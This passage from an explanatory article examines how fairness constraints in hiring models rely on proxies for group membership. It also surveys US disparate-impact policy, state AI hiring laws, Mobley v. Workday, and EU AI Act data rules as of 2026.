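This may change little if the files reveal group anyway. Write *x* for a person's file, *z* for the person's group and *f(x, z)* for a model that uses both. If some calculation *g* recovers group from the file, so that *z = g(x)*, then

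$$\tilde f(x) = f(x, g(x))$$

makes exactly the same decisions without a column for group. Lipton and colleagues argue that this model should be no less suspect in law than the original. They also point out a bad incentive, which is that engineers can make the method work better by adding inputs that reveal group but have nothing to do with the job.

When applicants' files only partly reveal their group, the model favours people whose files resemble those of the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past employers had considered only work experience. Men had 11 years on average and women 5, and women had longer hair. A training-only method nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. It reversed the old rule's decisions for some applicants, rejecting several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience and accepting some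 long-haired men.

A variant of the hiring example illustrates the drawback with numbers. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 A applicants and 400 of the 1,000 B applicants have strong files, and the company wants to accept 500 from each group. The files list sports clubs, which match an applicant's group 90% of the time.

| Accepted | Separate group cutoffs | Training-only method |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong files | 500 | 492 |
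| Group A, weak files | 0 | 8 |
| Group B, strong files | 400 | 392 |
| Group B, weak files | 100 | 108 |

The training-only model rejects a fifth of the applicants from typical A clubs who have strong files and accepts a fifth of those from typical B clubs who have weak files. Eight B applicants with strong files lose their places because they joined a typical A club.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, once the company has fixed how many people to accept from each group, no rule is more accurate than using a separate cutoff for each group. Separate cutoffs accept the highest scorers in each group, while any other rule with the same totals passes over somebody with a higher score for somebody with a lower one in the same group. The company can also set the cutoffs so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place.

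They also tested the methods on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. They changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected", then trained an ordinary model and a training-only one. The files revealed little about gender (an AUC of 0.59). Even so, the constraint moved 43 people from "admit" to "reject", including 5 women whose files looked typical of men. The ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The training-only method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

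*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a method helps applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, so women who want to enter male-dominated fields are worse off.

In the proof, accuracy means only agreement with the recorded label, so if managers favoured B applicants from their old schools, separate cutoffs would preserve that favouritism within group B. The proof also covers only equal acceptance rates, not equal opportunity. In the original hiring example, where equally many people in each group are qualified, a model with a training-only constraint accepts all of them and does not need to use the clubs. But when the groups' files differ, separate cutoffs, which US law forbids most clearly, are more accurate and easier to explain than a training-only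 constraint, which may be legal.

### US federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A month later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The EEOC also cut funding to state agencies that brought such claims.

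On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. In its view, unequal results should count only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. It would make each step of a case easier for employers:

- An employer would need only a reasonable business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job-related unless a worker showed otherwise.
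- Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- Their alternative would have to work equally well, including on cost.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact. The courts will decide whether the Office's reading is right. The Office relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar rule on voting rights.

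The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which had encouraged employers to correct disparities with race- or sex-conscious measures. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the withdrawal doesn't overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some such plans.

Another set of guidelines, from 1978, matters more to engineers because it says how employers should validate a hiring test. One accepted method is to show that scores correlate with important parts of people's work. A model doesn't meet that standard just by accurately predicting whom the managers would hire. The Office considers these requirements unlawful too, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

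If courts adopt the Office's reading, biased labels could help an employer's defense. Suppose rejected B applicants propose the model that accepts everyone who is qualified. On the company's old files, that model looks less accurate than the one that rejects all of group B, and the Office says the employer should win if effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". To rebut this, the applicants would need evidence about the true outcome, such as results from a blind skills test.

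Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has also made employers less sure whether to test for disparate impact at all. Stopping is also risky, because the Office accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination and private lawsuits can continue whatever the EEOC does.

### State laws

State and city laws still apply regardless of federal enforcement policy. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, comparing selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. California regulations that apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using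 ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

These laws push engineers towards testing by group, while the federal government warns against acting on the results. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel those laws by itself.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the most closely watched US case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software vendor Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that employers rejected him every time, often within minutes. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that on 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to continue.

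Workday had argued that California's discrimination law doesn't protect people from other states who apply for jobs outside California. Lin rejected this because the company allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

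At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so none of this is a finding that the software discriminates. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology looks only at qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability", but the software could still use proxies for those traits.

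The case could settle whether a vendor is directly liable for discrimination by its software. Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday might count as an agent of the employers that use it, which would bring it under federal employment law. If higher courts agree, vendors will have a stronger reason to check their labels, which they can often do more easily than an employer who never sees the training data.

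The June 2026 opinion affects only part of the case because the Office limited its analysis to Title VII. It explicitly excluded age discrimination, which a different statute covers. The disability and California claims are also based on other laws.

### The EU's rules on data

Systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 10 requires their developers to examine the training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

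Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The company would have to write down that it uses "hired" to stand for "qualified", which is the assumption that most needs checking. A careless reader of the rules could miss this requirement and accept the company's prejudiced hiring records, because they cover every applicant and correctly state whether each was hired.

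That check requires group data, and EU data protection law generally prohibits processing information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. This prohibition does not cover sex or age. The original Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data afterwards.

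Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a broader legal basis for bias detection among the changes. According to APEPIA (2025), the proposal moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to all AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities named this among their main concerns in January 2026.

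The amendment also delays the rules for hiring systems and other stand-alone high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The data requirements stay the same.

The exception allows a company to process sensitive data, but not to treat applicants differently because of it. Separate cutoffs must still comply with equal-treatment law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Kalanke* (1995) that an employer could not automatically prefer women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted such a preference where the employer also considered each candidate individually. A fixed bonus for one group looks more like the preference in *Kalanke*.

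### Is the correction itself discrimination?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer can't make up for one person's disadvantage by disadvantaging someone else because of race. It adds that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will quietly hire by quota. If an employer makes a change to alter the racial balance, the Office considers it intentional discrimination against the people who lose out, even if the change looks neutral. At most, it accepts race-conscious measures as a remedy for specific past discrimination.

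Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that the law protects qualified workers of every background. On this view, correcting a known error in the label makes the measurement more accurate and is not a preference for any group. Lipton and colleagues think that treating groups differently may sometimes correct for past discrimination or missing information, but may at other times be discrimination itself.

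Part of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose the company has 650 places, and the uncorrected model gives 500 to group A and 150 to group B. A correction that chooses at random among all 1,000 strong files would select about 325 from each group. If the managers were prejudiced, the 175 A applicants who lose places would have had them only because of that prejudice. If there was a real skills gap, the correction would reduce the number of capable hires from about 510 to 422, and the A applicants would have a much stronger complaint.

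Better evidence can't settle the rest of the dispute. Even if everyone agreed that the managers had been prejudiced, the Office would object to a formula that gives B applicants extra credit for their group, since it would also benefit people those managers had never rejected. A blind skills test avoids this objection because it applies the same standard to everyone. The Office presumes that knowledge tests and blind auditions are job-related, and a test based on the work itself would also resolve Burrows's question. If a US company adopts such a test, it should do so because the test measures ability better, and it should keep the evidence for that, since the Office would treat the same test as discrimination if the company had chosen it to change the racial balance.
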